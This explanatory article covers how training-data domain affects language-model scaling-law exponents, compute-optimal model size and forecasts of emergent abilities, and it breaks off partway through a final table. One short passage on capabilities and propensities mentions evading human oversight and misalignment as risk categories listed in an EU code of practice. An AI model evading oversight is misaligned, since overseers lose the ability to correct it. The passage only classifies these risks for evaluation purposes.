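# How the domain of training data changes scaling exponents and the prediction of emergent behaviour

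## Scaling laws, loss and emergent abilities

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a language model's prediction error to the model's size and the amount of training text. Researchers fit the formula to small training runs and use it to estimate the error of a larger and far more expensive run. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gave them the form that most later work starts from.

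Training corpora now combine web pages with code, mathematics and synthetic text, which is written by a model or a program. Researchers disagree about whether one scaling law covers all these domains and about how a model's prediction error relates to its abilities. A developer may know quite precisely how well the next model will predict text but not whether it will be able to find a security flaw in software.

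### Prediction error and its units

A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens beforehand. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half costs ln 2, or about 0.69. A probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6, and certainty costs nothing. The average over a text of T tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

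L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before it)

This number depends on how finely the tokenizer cuts, since larger pieces mean fewer but harder predictions. Many researchers therefore convert it to bits per byte, which spreads the total loss over the bytes that the text occupies in storage:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × L ÷ ln 2

*The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large mixed corpus, reports about 0.293 tokens per byte for the GPT-2 tokenizer. At that rate, a loss of 2.5 nats per token equals 1.06 bits per byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the same conversion to compare models with different tokenizers.

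Converting loss to bits per byte does not entirely remove the tokenizer's effect. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models that give every token the same probability. These models should all score the same, but on English web text the score is best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. A bigger vocabulary needs fewer tokens per byte but raises the loss on each token, and the two effects do not cancel. They also looked at one network that other researchers had trained 85 times on the same documents, each time with a different tokenizer. Bits per byte correlated only weakly with test results, and the strongest correlation, on grade-school mathematics problems, was −0.30. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) notes that a character takes about one byte in English and about three in Chinese, so the height of a curve also partly reflects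 how the writing system is encoded.

### The law and its symbols

The standard law has three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights of the network, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. Together they make up the reducible loss. The exponents α and β set how fast each term shrinks as N or D grows, while the coefficients A and B set how large it is at a given scale.

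In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 88 models of 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on each of six corpora and fitted the law to each corpus separately. The table gives their results for FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages, and StarCoder, a collection of source code.

| Symbol | Meaning | Web text (FineWeb) | Code (StarCoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
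| E | Loss floor | 2.15 | 0.86 |
| A | Coefficient for parameters | 1,640 | 7,750 |
| α | Exponent for parameters | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| B | Coefficient for data | 4,200 | 4,190 |
| β | Exponent for data | 0.42 | 0.44 |

For a model with 500 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, the web-text values give a loss of 2.71. The irreducible floor accounts for 2.15 of that, and the reducible 0.56 splits about evenly between the model term and the data term. For the same model size and token count, the code values give a loss of 1.15, of which 0.29 is reducible.

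The exponent β determines how much more data is needed to shrink the data term. Multiplying D by k divides the term by k^β, so halving it requires k = 2^(1/β). That is about 5 times as much data at β = 0.42, about 10 times at β = 0.3 and 32 times at β = 0.2. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the same expression for any resource. B does not affect this factor. A corpus with a larger B needs more data to bring the term down to the same size, by a multiple that is the same at every scale, whereas a corpus with a smaller β falls further behind as training continues.

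The additive form is an approximation that treats the effects of model size and data as independent. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that they interact, so raising N and D together lowers the loss by more than the two separate effects combined. The additive law's errors reached several percent where N and D were most out of proportion. *Skaling* instead raises the sum of the two reducible terms to a fitted power. On the paper's own grid of runs, this cut the average error on forecasts for larger models with more data from 5.17% to 0.70%.

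### Dividing a compute budget

Training takes roughly six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so the computation for a run is C = 6ND. With C fixed, a bigger model means less data. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law leaves one unknown:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the model term falls and the data term rises. The lowest loss lies where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition through by N gives

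αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point one percent more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as one percent more data. Replacing D by C/(6N) again and solving for N yields

N_opt = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Zhao and Ren show that no other minimum exists. When α and β are equal, both quantities grow as the square root of C, so the compute-optimal ratio D/N stays constant. With 100 times more compute, the best model is then 10 times larger and trained on 10 times as much data. For code, the table gives a larger α than β, so the best D grows faster than the best N. The same increase in compute would then make the best model about 8 times larger, trained on about 13 times as many tokens.

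The coefficients of a scaling law help determine the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. Developers often quote 20 tokens per parameter, which Zhao and Ren treat as a calibration for one regime. Many developers deliberately train small models on more tokens than is optimal, because small models cost less to run after training. Meta, for example, trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

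### Comparing losses across domains

Loss is much lower on code mostly because code is more predictable text, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that models of code are better models. Source code follows a strict grammar and repeats variable names, while the next word of a novel is much less constrained.

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 models on 14 categories of newly published text. It reports loss as the size to which a model could compress a text, as a percentage of the original size (bits per byte divided by eight, times 100). Google's Gemma-4-31B, with 31 billion parameters, reached 9.17% on English fiction and 3.16% on C++ code. Falcon-H1-0.5B, about sixty times smaller, reached 6.20% on C++. The small model's loss on C++ is lower than the large model's on fiction, but this doesn't make it the better model, because the texts differ. Comparing the two on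 the same C++ files is informative, and there the large model needs about half as many bits. Across the 80 models, those that compressed technical text better also tended to score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects (the rank correlation between compressed size and score was −0.88). The correlations in the tokenizer experiment were much weaker, probably because its 85 models differed in little besides the tokenizer, while these 80 differ greatly in size and training.

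"Domain" can refer to the text a model is trained on or the text it is tested on. Tan and colleagues varied only the test text. They fitted a power law in model size to each type of text, using the same 80 models, and obtained an exponent of 0.317 for code and 0.146 for fiction. As models grow, loss therefore approaches its floor faster on code than on fiction. These results don't show what would happen if a developer put more code into the training corpus, because each model's training data stayed the same.

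Brandfonbrener and colleagues also varied the training text. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, they projected a loss floor of 2.12 for models trained on educational web pages and 2.48 for models trained on code. When they tested models trained on general web text on their ability to predict code, each further improvement on web text brought a smaller improvement on code, and the projected loss floor stayed well above what training directly on code would reach.

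### Abilities and dispositions

General loss, the average error on a broad corpus, falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on particular tasks do not always improve smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an early example in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Under the usual definition, from Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolation from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Because a model's strength depends on more than its size, this section uses a slightly wider definition, in which an emergent ability is absent in weaker models and present in stronger ones, with little warning in between.

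Some researchers define the onset of an emergent ability by a value of the loss instead of a model size. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell want evidence, beyond a jump in a score, that the network has reorganised internally so that some simpler mechanism explains the new behaviour.

Some of the apparent suddenness of emergent abilities can come from how tasks are scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and a grader accepts only answers with all ten correct. If the model gets each step right with probability q, given that the earlier ones were right, it passes with probability q^10. At q = 0.5 it passes 0.1% of the time, at 0.8 it passes 11%, and at 0.95 it passes 60%. Zhao and Ren explain that steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump on the task. Berti and colleagues doubt that scoring explains all of the suddenness, because some jumps, including one in French-to-English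 translation, persist when graders give partial credit.

A capability is what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and distinguishes this from performance on a given occasion. A disposition, which much of the literature calls a propensity, is what a system tends to do or endorse. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) also uses the term "propensity", and sets a lower and an upper limit for each test item, so a model can have too much or too little of a trait for a task.

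A model's propensities, or what it tends to do, can vary independently of its capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tested four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes the same distinction. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the code lists offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight as capabilities, and lawlessness and misalignment with human intent as propensities. General loss is more directly related to capability than to propensity. A model reaches a low loss by predicting both the honest and the dishonest text in its corpus, so the average loss does not show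 which kind it will tend to produce.

### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree, to begin with, about which parts of the law a training domain changes. On one view all domains share roughly the same exponents, and only the floor and the coefficients differ. Much of the case rests on a loss-to-loss law, a fitted curve that predicts one loss from another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues paired models of equal N and D from two corpora, labelled 0 and 1, and fitted

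L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

If κ equals 1, the corpora have the same exponents and K only rescales the reducible loss. The reported values of κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13. These are close to 1, but the difference was large enough that assuming a straight line made the extrapolations substantially worse.

The opposing view is that the statistics of a corpus determine its exponents. Zhao and Ren derive a model in which β is smaller when the corpus's less common patterns are rarer. Differences in exponents matter more as training grows. If β is 0.30 in one domain and 0.35 in another, a thousand times more data shrinks the data term to 13% of its former size in the first and 9% in the second. The evidence is also less clear because the fitted exponents depend on the choice of formula. The table above shows α at 0.55 for code and 0.43 for web text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted the same runs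 with a formula in which N and D interact and got 0.45 and 0.41.

Researchers also disagree about whether general loss still predicts abilities when the data mixture (the share of training tokens from each domain) changes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, assume that models with equal pretraining loss have equal capabilities. They cite evidence that this holds when size, architecture or even tokenizer changes, but only while the pretraining data stay fixed. Berti and colleagues point to a case where, under a shift in the data, two models had the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss) but dramatically different abilities.

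One possible workaround is to forecast task loss, the prediction error on the correct answers of a particular test. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the curve from general loss to test error differed between their six training corpora, but the curve from task loss to test error was roughly the same for all six. This helps only if researchers can forecast task loss for a data mixture that has not yet been used at scale. It also requires a test with known correct answers, which is easier to write for chemistry than for a tendency to deceive.

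## The view that all text domains share one law after rescaling

On this view, a scaling law fitted to one kind of text also holds for another once a few of its constants are rescaled. A developer who has studied web text thoroughly would need only a handful of small training runs to learn how loss falls on code or mathematics. The idea dates back to the first scaling laws for language models.

### Results from 2020

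Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a general scrape of the web. As the models grew, the loss on these other texts fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2, with a small gap that widened very slowly. The loss on WebText2 was almost enough to predict the loss on the other texts, regardless of the model's depth or training time. But the test texts were mostly prose, and Kaplan and colleagues did not train the models on any other corpus.

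Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained separate models on images, video, image-caption pairs and program-generated mathematics problems. The exponent α relating loss to model size was 0.24 for video, 0.16 for the mathematics problems and 0.13 for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Shrinking the same images to 8 by 8 pixels raised the exponent to 0.24.

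The best way to divide compute between model size and data varied much less across domains. The compute-optimal model size N grew as a power of compute C, with an exponent between 0.64 and 0.75 in every domain, including 0.69 for mathematics and 0.73 for language. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent near 0.5 for language in 2022, so the 2020 method probably overstated the exponent in every domain. If the error was the same in all of them, the corrected exponents would still be similar.

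### From one training corpus to another

Brandfonbrener and colleagues made the comparison for text. Besides FineWeb and StarCoder, they used FineWeb's educational subset FineWeb-Edu, the mixed collections SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus, and the mathematical ProofPile 2. They trained 528 models with budgets from 2 × 10^17 to 4.84 × 10^19 floating-point operations, all with the same architecture, tokenizer, batch size and peak learning rate. Each run had its own complete learning-rate schedule, and they used only the final loss. To test extrapolation, they also trained one model of 3.3 billion parameters on each corpus and kept these six out of the fits. Each of the six used 10^21 operations, about 20 times the largest budget in the main set, and roughly 50 billion tokens.

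Their loss-to-loss law for models with equal N and D is a train-to-train law, because each loss comes from a model's own training corpus:

L₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

The calculation converts the loss of a model trained on the source corpus (labelled 0) into the loss of a model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens from the target corpus (labelled 1). Subtracting the source's floor E₀ from the first model's loss leaves its reducible loss. Raising that to the power κ and multiplying by K gives the second model's reducible loss, and adding the target's floor E₁ gives its full loss.

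With FineWeb-Edu as source and StarCoder as target, the fitted values were κ = 1.10 and K = 0.63, and the floors were 1.97 for FineWeb-Edu and 0.85 for StarCoder. A FineWeb-Edu model with a loss of 2.47 has a reducible loss of 0.50. Raised to the power 1.10, this becomes 0.47, and multiplying by 0.63 gives 0.29. Adding the StarCoder floor, the matching code model should have a loss of about 1.14.

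Taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line:

ln(L₁ − E₁) = ln K + κ × ln(L₀ − E₀)

The slope κ compares the two rates of improvement, and K sets the height of the line. The floors come from each corpus's separate scaling law, so only κ and K need to be fitted for each pair. The fitted curves described the small models well and also came close to the losses of the 3.3-billion-parameter models.

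The lowest and highest values of κ, 0.88 and 1.13, both came from pairing SlimPajama with StarCoder, with the source and target swapped. When the source's reducible loss halves, a target with κ = 1.13 has its reducible loss fall to 0.46 of its former value (0.5^1.13), compared with 0.54 at κ = 0.88. The gap widens slowly with scale. With the exponents fitted to SlimPajama, a thousand times more computation, divided optimally, cuts the reducible loss to about 24% of its starting value, compared with about 20% for a target with κ = 1.13.

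K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72, and both extremes came from the pair SmolLM Corpus and ProofPile 2. The corpora therefore differ mostly in how much reducible loss remains at a given scale, and less in how fast that loss shrinks.

Floors are hard to estimate, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that bad estimates explain many of their poorer fits. Bad estimates also make κ uncertain. The fitted floor for SlimPajama is 1.97 with one formula and 2.01 with another. If the true floor were 1.97 and a researcher used 2.01, a fall in reducible loss from 1.00 to 0.50 would look like a fall from 0.96 to 0.46, and a true κ of 1 would be estimated as about 0.94. Errors like this could account for some of the reported spread in κ, which would mean the exponents are even closer together, but they could equally hide a real difference.

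*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found curves of the same form with other tokenizers and with Mamba, an architecture quite unlike the transformer. But it compared a single model's losses on two texts, so the result doesn't test the translation from one training corpus to another.

### Why the best model size stays the same

The train-to-train law does not fit together with the additive law. Raising A/N^α + B/D^β to a power other than 1 produces a formula that is no longer a sum of one model term and one data term. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore took the combined formula that Kaplan and colleagues had used and added a floor:

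L = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β

A and B are now measured in parameters and tokens, so their values can't be compared with those in the additive law. Putting this formula into the train-to-train law gives

L₁ − E₁ = K × ((A₀/N)^(α₀/β₀) + B₀/D)^(κβ₀)

The outer exponent has become κβ₀, so β₁ = κβ₀. The ratio of α to β inside the bracket is unchanged, so α₁ = κα₀. The law thus multiplies both exponents by the same number. Moving K inside the bracket multiplies both terms there by K^(1/(κβ₀)), which yields the new coefficients:

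A₁ = K^(1/(κα₀)) × A₀ and B₁ = K^(1/(κβ₀)) × B₀

For FineWeb-Edu, α was 0.41 and β was 0.46. Multiplying these by 1.10 gives 0.45 and 0.51 for code, while a separate fit to the code models gave 0.45 and 0.47. The translated coefficients are about 2.4 × 10^7 parameters and 3.6 × 10^8 tokens, compared with 2.2 × 10^7 and 3.8 × 10^8 in the separate fit. Both methods use the same code models, so their agreement shows that the formulas are consistent with each other but is not a forecast.

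The compute-optimal N depends on the ratio of α to β and on the relative weight of the two terms in the bracket. The translation changes neither, so the best model size for a given budget is the same on both corpora. There is also a simpler argument. When κ and K are positive, L₁ rises whenever L₀ rises, so ranking all the ways to allocate a fixed compute budget by loss on web text gives the same order as ranking them by loss on code. The same allocation is therefore best for both. This holds whenever one loss is an increasing function of the other.

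The separate fits support this. In the combined formula, the best model size N grew with compute C as C^0.50 to C^0.52 on all six corpora, though nothing in the fitting required the exponents to match. But when Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted the additive law to the same runs, they got exponents of 0.50 for the four web and mixed corpora, 0.46 for mathematics and 0.45 for code. Both formulas describe the losses reasonably well, so whether the exponent is the same across corpora depends on which formula is right. The large models can't show which is right, because there is only one per corpus and all six are the same size.

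Results on web text give this view some independent support. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a compute-optimal ratio of about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for two large pools of web pages and several ways of selecting documents from them. The ratio showed no clear trend as compute grew. However, selecting different web pages is a much smaller change than replacing web pages with code.

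### A new corpus from eight runs

The view is attractive in practice because it lets a developer fit a law for a new corpus with few training runs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues imagined a developer who already has 88 models trained on one corpus and can train only eight small ones on another. Fitting a separate law to the eight new models means estimating five numbers (E, A, B, α and β) from eight losses. With translation, the developer pairs each new model with an old one of the same N and D and estimates three numbers (K, κ and the new floor E₁). The floor has to be fitted together with K and κ because eight runs are too few to obtain it from a separate law. The formulas above then turn the old law into one for the new corpus.

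They scored each method by the share of variation in loss it explained across all 88 models on the target corpus. A law fitted to all 88 explained 98.7% to 99.2%, depending on the corpus. Translation from eight runs explained 98.6% to 99.1%, averaged over the five possible sources. A law fitted to the eight runs alone explained 92.8% to 97.5% on five corpora and only 45% on the sixth.

These scores cover only models within the original range of sizes, so they provide little evidence about extrapolation. They also provide little evidence about the best model size, which the translated law takes unchanged from the source. In the additive fits, the best model at the largest budget in the main set has about 750 million parameters for FineWeb and 600 million for StarCoder. Training the code model at the web-text size would raise its loss by only about 0.002, so a law can score well and still give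 the wrong model size. A developer can therefore use eight runs to forecast the loss on a new corpus with some confidence, but should check the model size separately before an expensive run.

### Fixed exponents and free coefficients

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents α and β are both about one third for current language models, whatever the text, and that data and architecture mainly change the coefficients.

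Their argument for β starts with softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. The next token is often nearly certain, so the model has to learn a sharply peaked distribution, and the gradients that train it shrink as it gets close. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), which Liu and Gore wrote with two colleagues, shows that this alone can make the loss fall in proportion to the inverse cube root of training time, even if the data has no special structure. If every training step uses fresh text, training time is roughly proportional to D, so β is near one third.

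The argument for α is based on the network's width and depth. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and the resulting error is inversely proportional to width. A second error is inversely proportional to depth, because many layers perform similar computations and their errors average out. N is roughly 12 × width² × depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as the cube root of N, so both errors shrink as N^(−1/3) and α is also one third.

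Liu and Gore tested this on published families of models. For four Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the exponent for training time was between 0.31 and 0.37 when they left it free. Two earlier fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' models gave β values of 0.28 and 0.37. This is decent evidence that exponents are similar across families of models, but weaker evidence that they are similar across domains, because Liu and Gore leave controlled changes to the training text to future work. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' additive fits gave β between 0.42 and 0.45 on every corpus, which is a narrow range but well above one third. Liu and Gore expect their law to hold only for large, well-trained models, which may explain the gap.

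Fixed exponents do not imply a fixed model size. With both exponents at one third, the compute-optimal ratio is

D/N = (B/A)³

If code raised B by 20% relative to A, the best ratio would rise by 73%. Henighan and colleagues had already found that the best network shape differs between domains. Their mathematics models did best with a width about 5 times the depth, compared with about 100 times for language. In Liu and Gore's theory, the best shape depends only on coefficients. Their version of the one-law view therefore predicts that a change of domain can change the best ratio but not the exponents, whereas in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' version it can change the exponents, but only together, and does not change the best ratio.

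### What would refute it

Both versions allow code to have a lower loss floor than web text, or a different amount of reducible loss at a given scale. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also accept exponents that differ by about a tenth, but clearly different exponents in large, well-trained models would count against Liu and Gore's version. Liu and Gore do allow that exponents may depend on the data early in training.

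The train-to-train law would fail if the same training plans ranked differently by loss in two domains. A researcher could check this without fitting exponents or floors. The additive fits imply that a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 4.7 billion tokens of FineWeb should reach the same loss, about 2.70, as one with 300 million parameters trained on 26 billion tokens. If a single curve connects web text to code, two code models with these sizes and token counts must also have equal losses. The additive fits instead predict 1.16 for the larger model and 1.14 for the smaller one, because code would benefit more from the extra data. A reliable gap like this would refute both the translation and the claim that the best model size is the same for both domains. The most direct evidence against this version of the view would therefore be that code needs more tokens per parameter than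 web text.

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that such a test needs runs with widely different ratios of tokens to parameters. If every run has the same D/N, the model term and the data term shrink together, and when α and β are close, a fit can determine little more than the sum of the two terms. They checked 24 published sets of runs, and 13 fell short of their standard for telling the two terms apart. The expected gap is also small. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varied by about 0.02 between runs that differed only in random seed, which is as large as the difference between the two code models. A convincing test would have to repeat each run several times or use even more lopsided ratios.

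## The view that the statistics of a corpus set its exponent

If the statistics of a corpus set its exponents, a theory should be able to calculate α or β from them. Several theories offer a formula, but most rely on quantities that are hard to measure in real text. One theory from 2026 needs only two measurable quantities and predicted β fairly well for two small corpora, but neither corpus was code or mathematics.

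### Dimensions and frequencies

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed a geometric explanation. They picture a trained network as placing its inputs on a manifold, a surface with d dimensions, and cutting it into small regions. With N parameters the network can form about N regions, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network's output is roughly linear within each region, its error grows as the square of the width, and the loss grows as the square of the error. The reducible loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d), which gives

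α ≈ 4/d

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to dataset size. More training examples divide the manifold more finely, so β is also inversely proportional to d. In their experiments with images, changing the dataset or adding noise changed the exponent a lot, while merging the image classes into broader ones did not. This suggests the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels.

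The formula α ≈ 4/d worked well for small networks trained to imitate random functions, but not for language. Sharma and Kaplan took α = 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 fit, which implies about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. They consider this consistent with their theory because 4/d is strictly a lower bound on α. However, the 2020 fit had no loss floor, and fits with a floor give much larger exponents. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' value for web text, α = 0.43, would imply only about 9 dimensions. The bound still holds, but it is too loose to predict the exponent. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) also object that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold.

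Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, started instead from how often things occur. His learner simply memorises. Each example contains one item, and the learner gets it right only if it has seen that item before. Suppose the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+s), as in Zipf's law for words. After D examples the learner has seen most items more frequent than 1/D, which are roughly the first D^(1/(1+s)) on the list. The items it has not seen have a combined probability proportional to D^(−s/(1+s)), so

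β = s/(1+s)

β is 0.5 when s = 1 and 0.2 when s = 0.25. The shape of the curve also depends on the data. If there are finitely many items, all equally common, the error falls exponentially. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's independent items with data generated by layers of nested rules, for which the learning curve is S-shaped.

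Michaud, Liu and colleagues applied the same frequency law to skills in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They assumed that a network learns separate skills, starting with the most used, and that each takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills learned is then proportional to N, which gives α = s. The data exponent is β = α/(1+α), the same as Hutter's. They tested this on 500 artificial problems with s = 0.4. The loss on each problem dropped suddenly once the network was large enough or had enough data, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly as a power law.

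In real language models, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of only one, so a typical token seems to depend on many skills. Their formula also doesn't match the fits for FineWeb and StarCoder. For web text, the α of 0.43 implies a β of 0.30, but the fitted β was 0.42. For code, the α of 0.55 implies a β of 0.35, but the fitted β was 0.44.

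### Entropy and correlations

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts β from two properties of a corpus, without fitting any constants or guessing at dimensions or skills.

One property is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. The conditional entropy H_n is the loss of an ideal predictor that sees only the previous n tokens:

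H_n = −average of ln P(next token | previous n tokens)

More context never makes an ideal predictor worse, so H_n falls towards a limit H_∞, which plays the role of the loss floor E. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it does so as a power law:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The other property is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. For every pair of tokens u and v, they compare how often v appears n positions after u with how often it would if the two were independent:

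C_uv(n) = P(u, and v n positions later) − P(u) × P(v)

These numbers form a large matrix, and its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at distance n. They assume that this also falls as a power law, n^(−ρ). (The paper writes β for this rate, so ρ replaces it here.)

The derivation asks how far back a model can learn to look. A sample of D tokens gives an estimate of C(n) with a random error proportional to D^(−1/2). A correlation is detectable only if it is larger than this error, so the longest useful distance is where n^(−ρ) equals D^(−1/2), up to a constant:

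n* ∝ D^(1/(2ρ))

If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to H_n*. Putting n* into the entropy law gives

L − E ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2ρ)), so β = γ/(2ρ)

More data therefore helps mainly by letting the model use more distant context. A corpus has a larger β if its correlations fade slowly, because each increase in data extends the useful context further. It also has a larger β if its entropy falls quickly, because each extension removes more of the reducible loss.

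The formula depends on the model learning quickly to use the context within its reach. If the extra loss from using that context badly shrinks as D^(−δ), the full result is

β = min(δ, γ/(2ρ))

Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and simple n-gram models to learn too slowly for the formula to hold. They expect many deep architectures to have the same exponent on a given corpus and differ only in their coefficients.

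### Tests on TinyStories and WikiText

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured ρ by counting pairs of tokens. Counting can't give γ, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length, so they trained models on increasing amounts of text and used the loss at each context length as an upper limit on H_n. At short lengths the losses settled on the same curve for several kinds of model, which suggests that the curve is a property of the text. A researcher still has to train some models before using the formula.

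They then trained a separate model for each dataset size, large enough that a bigger model did no better, and measured β from the losses. The table gives predicted β with a range of one standard error either side, and measured β with a 95% confidence interval.

| Quantity | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy decay, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation decay, ρ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
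| Predicted β | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured β, first 5 points | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured β, first 8 points | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Measured β, first 12 points | 0.149–0.175 | not available |

For TinyStories, the central prediction is an exponent of 0.325/(2 × 0.88) = 0.185. With ten times as much data, the useful context should become about 3.7 times longer and the reducible loss should fall to about 65% of its previous value. The measured exponents agree well with both predictions, which is the best evidence so far that the statistics of a text can determine its exponent.

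The evidence that the two corpora differ is less firm. The measured ranges are clearly separate when the fit uses eight points, but the TinyStories exponent gradually falls as larger datasets are added, and with twelve points its range overlaps the one for WikiText, though Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to break down once the useful context approaches a model's maximum context length. The WikiText prediction is also imprecise, because its γ comes from only three points and its ρ from six distances of up to 32 tokens.

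The theory can be tested in more detail by measuring the loss at each context length separately. If the theory is right, multiplying each loss by n^γ and dividing D by n^(2ρ) should make the curves coincide. For GPT-2-style models they nearly did, and the match was visibly worse when ρ was outside its measured range. But for Llama-style models trained on TinyStories, the curves matched best with ρ near 0.65. That value would imply a β of 0.25, which is too high, although the measured slope for these models was still compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

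They also checked the assumption about fast learning with a GPT-2-style model on TinyStories. The loss at each context length up to 12 tokens approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell, as the formula requires.

These values of β can't be compared with the 0.42 to 0.45 that Brandfonbrener and colleagues found, because Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the whole loss without subtracting a floor, which makes exponents look smaller. They fitted both γ and the measured β this way, so comparing prediction with measurement is still reasonably fair. They also trained their models for as long as it helped on a limited dataset, whereas Liu and Gore derive their exponent of one third for training in which nearly every step uses fresh text. The results therefore don't directly refute a universal exponent for that kind of training.

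The largest uncertainty is scale. In these experiments the useful context reached only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that the loss of several language models keeps falling slowly at much longer context lengths, but γ may not stay the same at those lengths. In WikiText the correlations already change their rate of decay at around 32 tokens. By the formula, a change in γ would also change β once a model had enough data to use the longer context.

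### Power-law loss without power-law data

Hutter, Michaud and colleagues, and Cagnetta and colleagues all trace the power law in the loss to power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a power law in the loss requires power laws in the data. They generated sequences by random walks on a graph, a network of points joined by lines. Each point is a token, and the next token is a random neighbour of the current one. In their main experiment, the graph had about 8,000 points and 53,000 randomly placed lines. All points had similar numbers of neighbours, and correlations along the walk decayed exponentially, so the data contained no power laws.

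The loss of small transformers on these walks still followed a power law, with an average α of 1.03 and β of 0.75. For loss against data, the average squared error of the best power-law fit was about 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential fit. Counting how often each token follows another would give a β of 1, so the transformers' loss fell more slowly with more data than it would with counting.

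Barkeshli and colleagues then moved step by step towards real language. They started with text in which each token depends only on the one before it, generated from the pair frequencies in FineWeb-Edu. They then used text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally FineWeb-Edu itself. In every case in the table, the model trained on the text was a two-layer transformer with a context of 50 tokens.

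| Training text | Estimated entropy (nats per token) | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token pairs only | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| From a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| From a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
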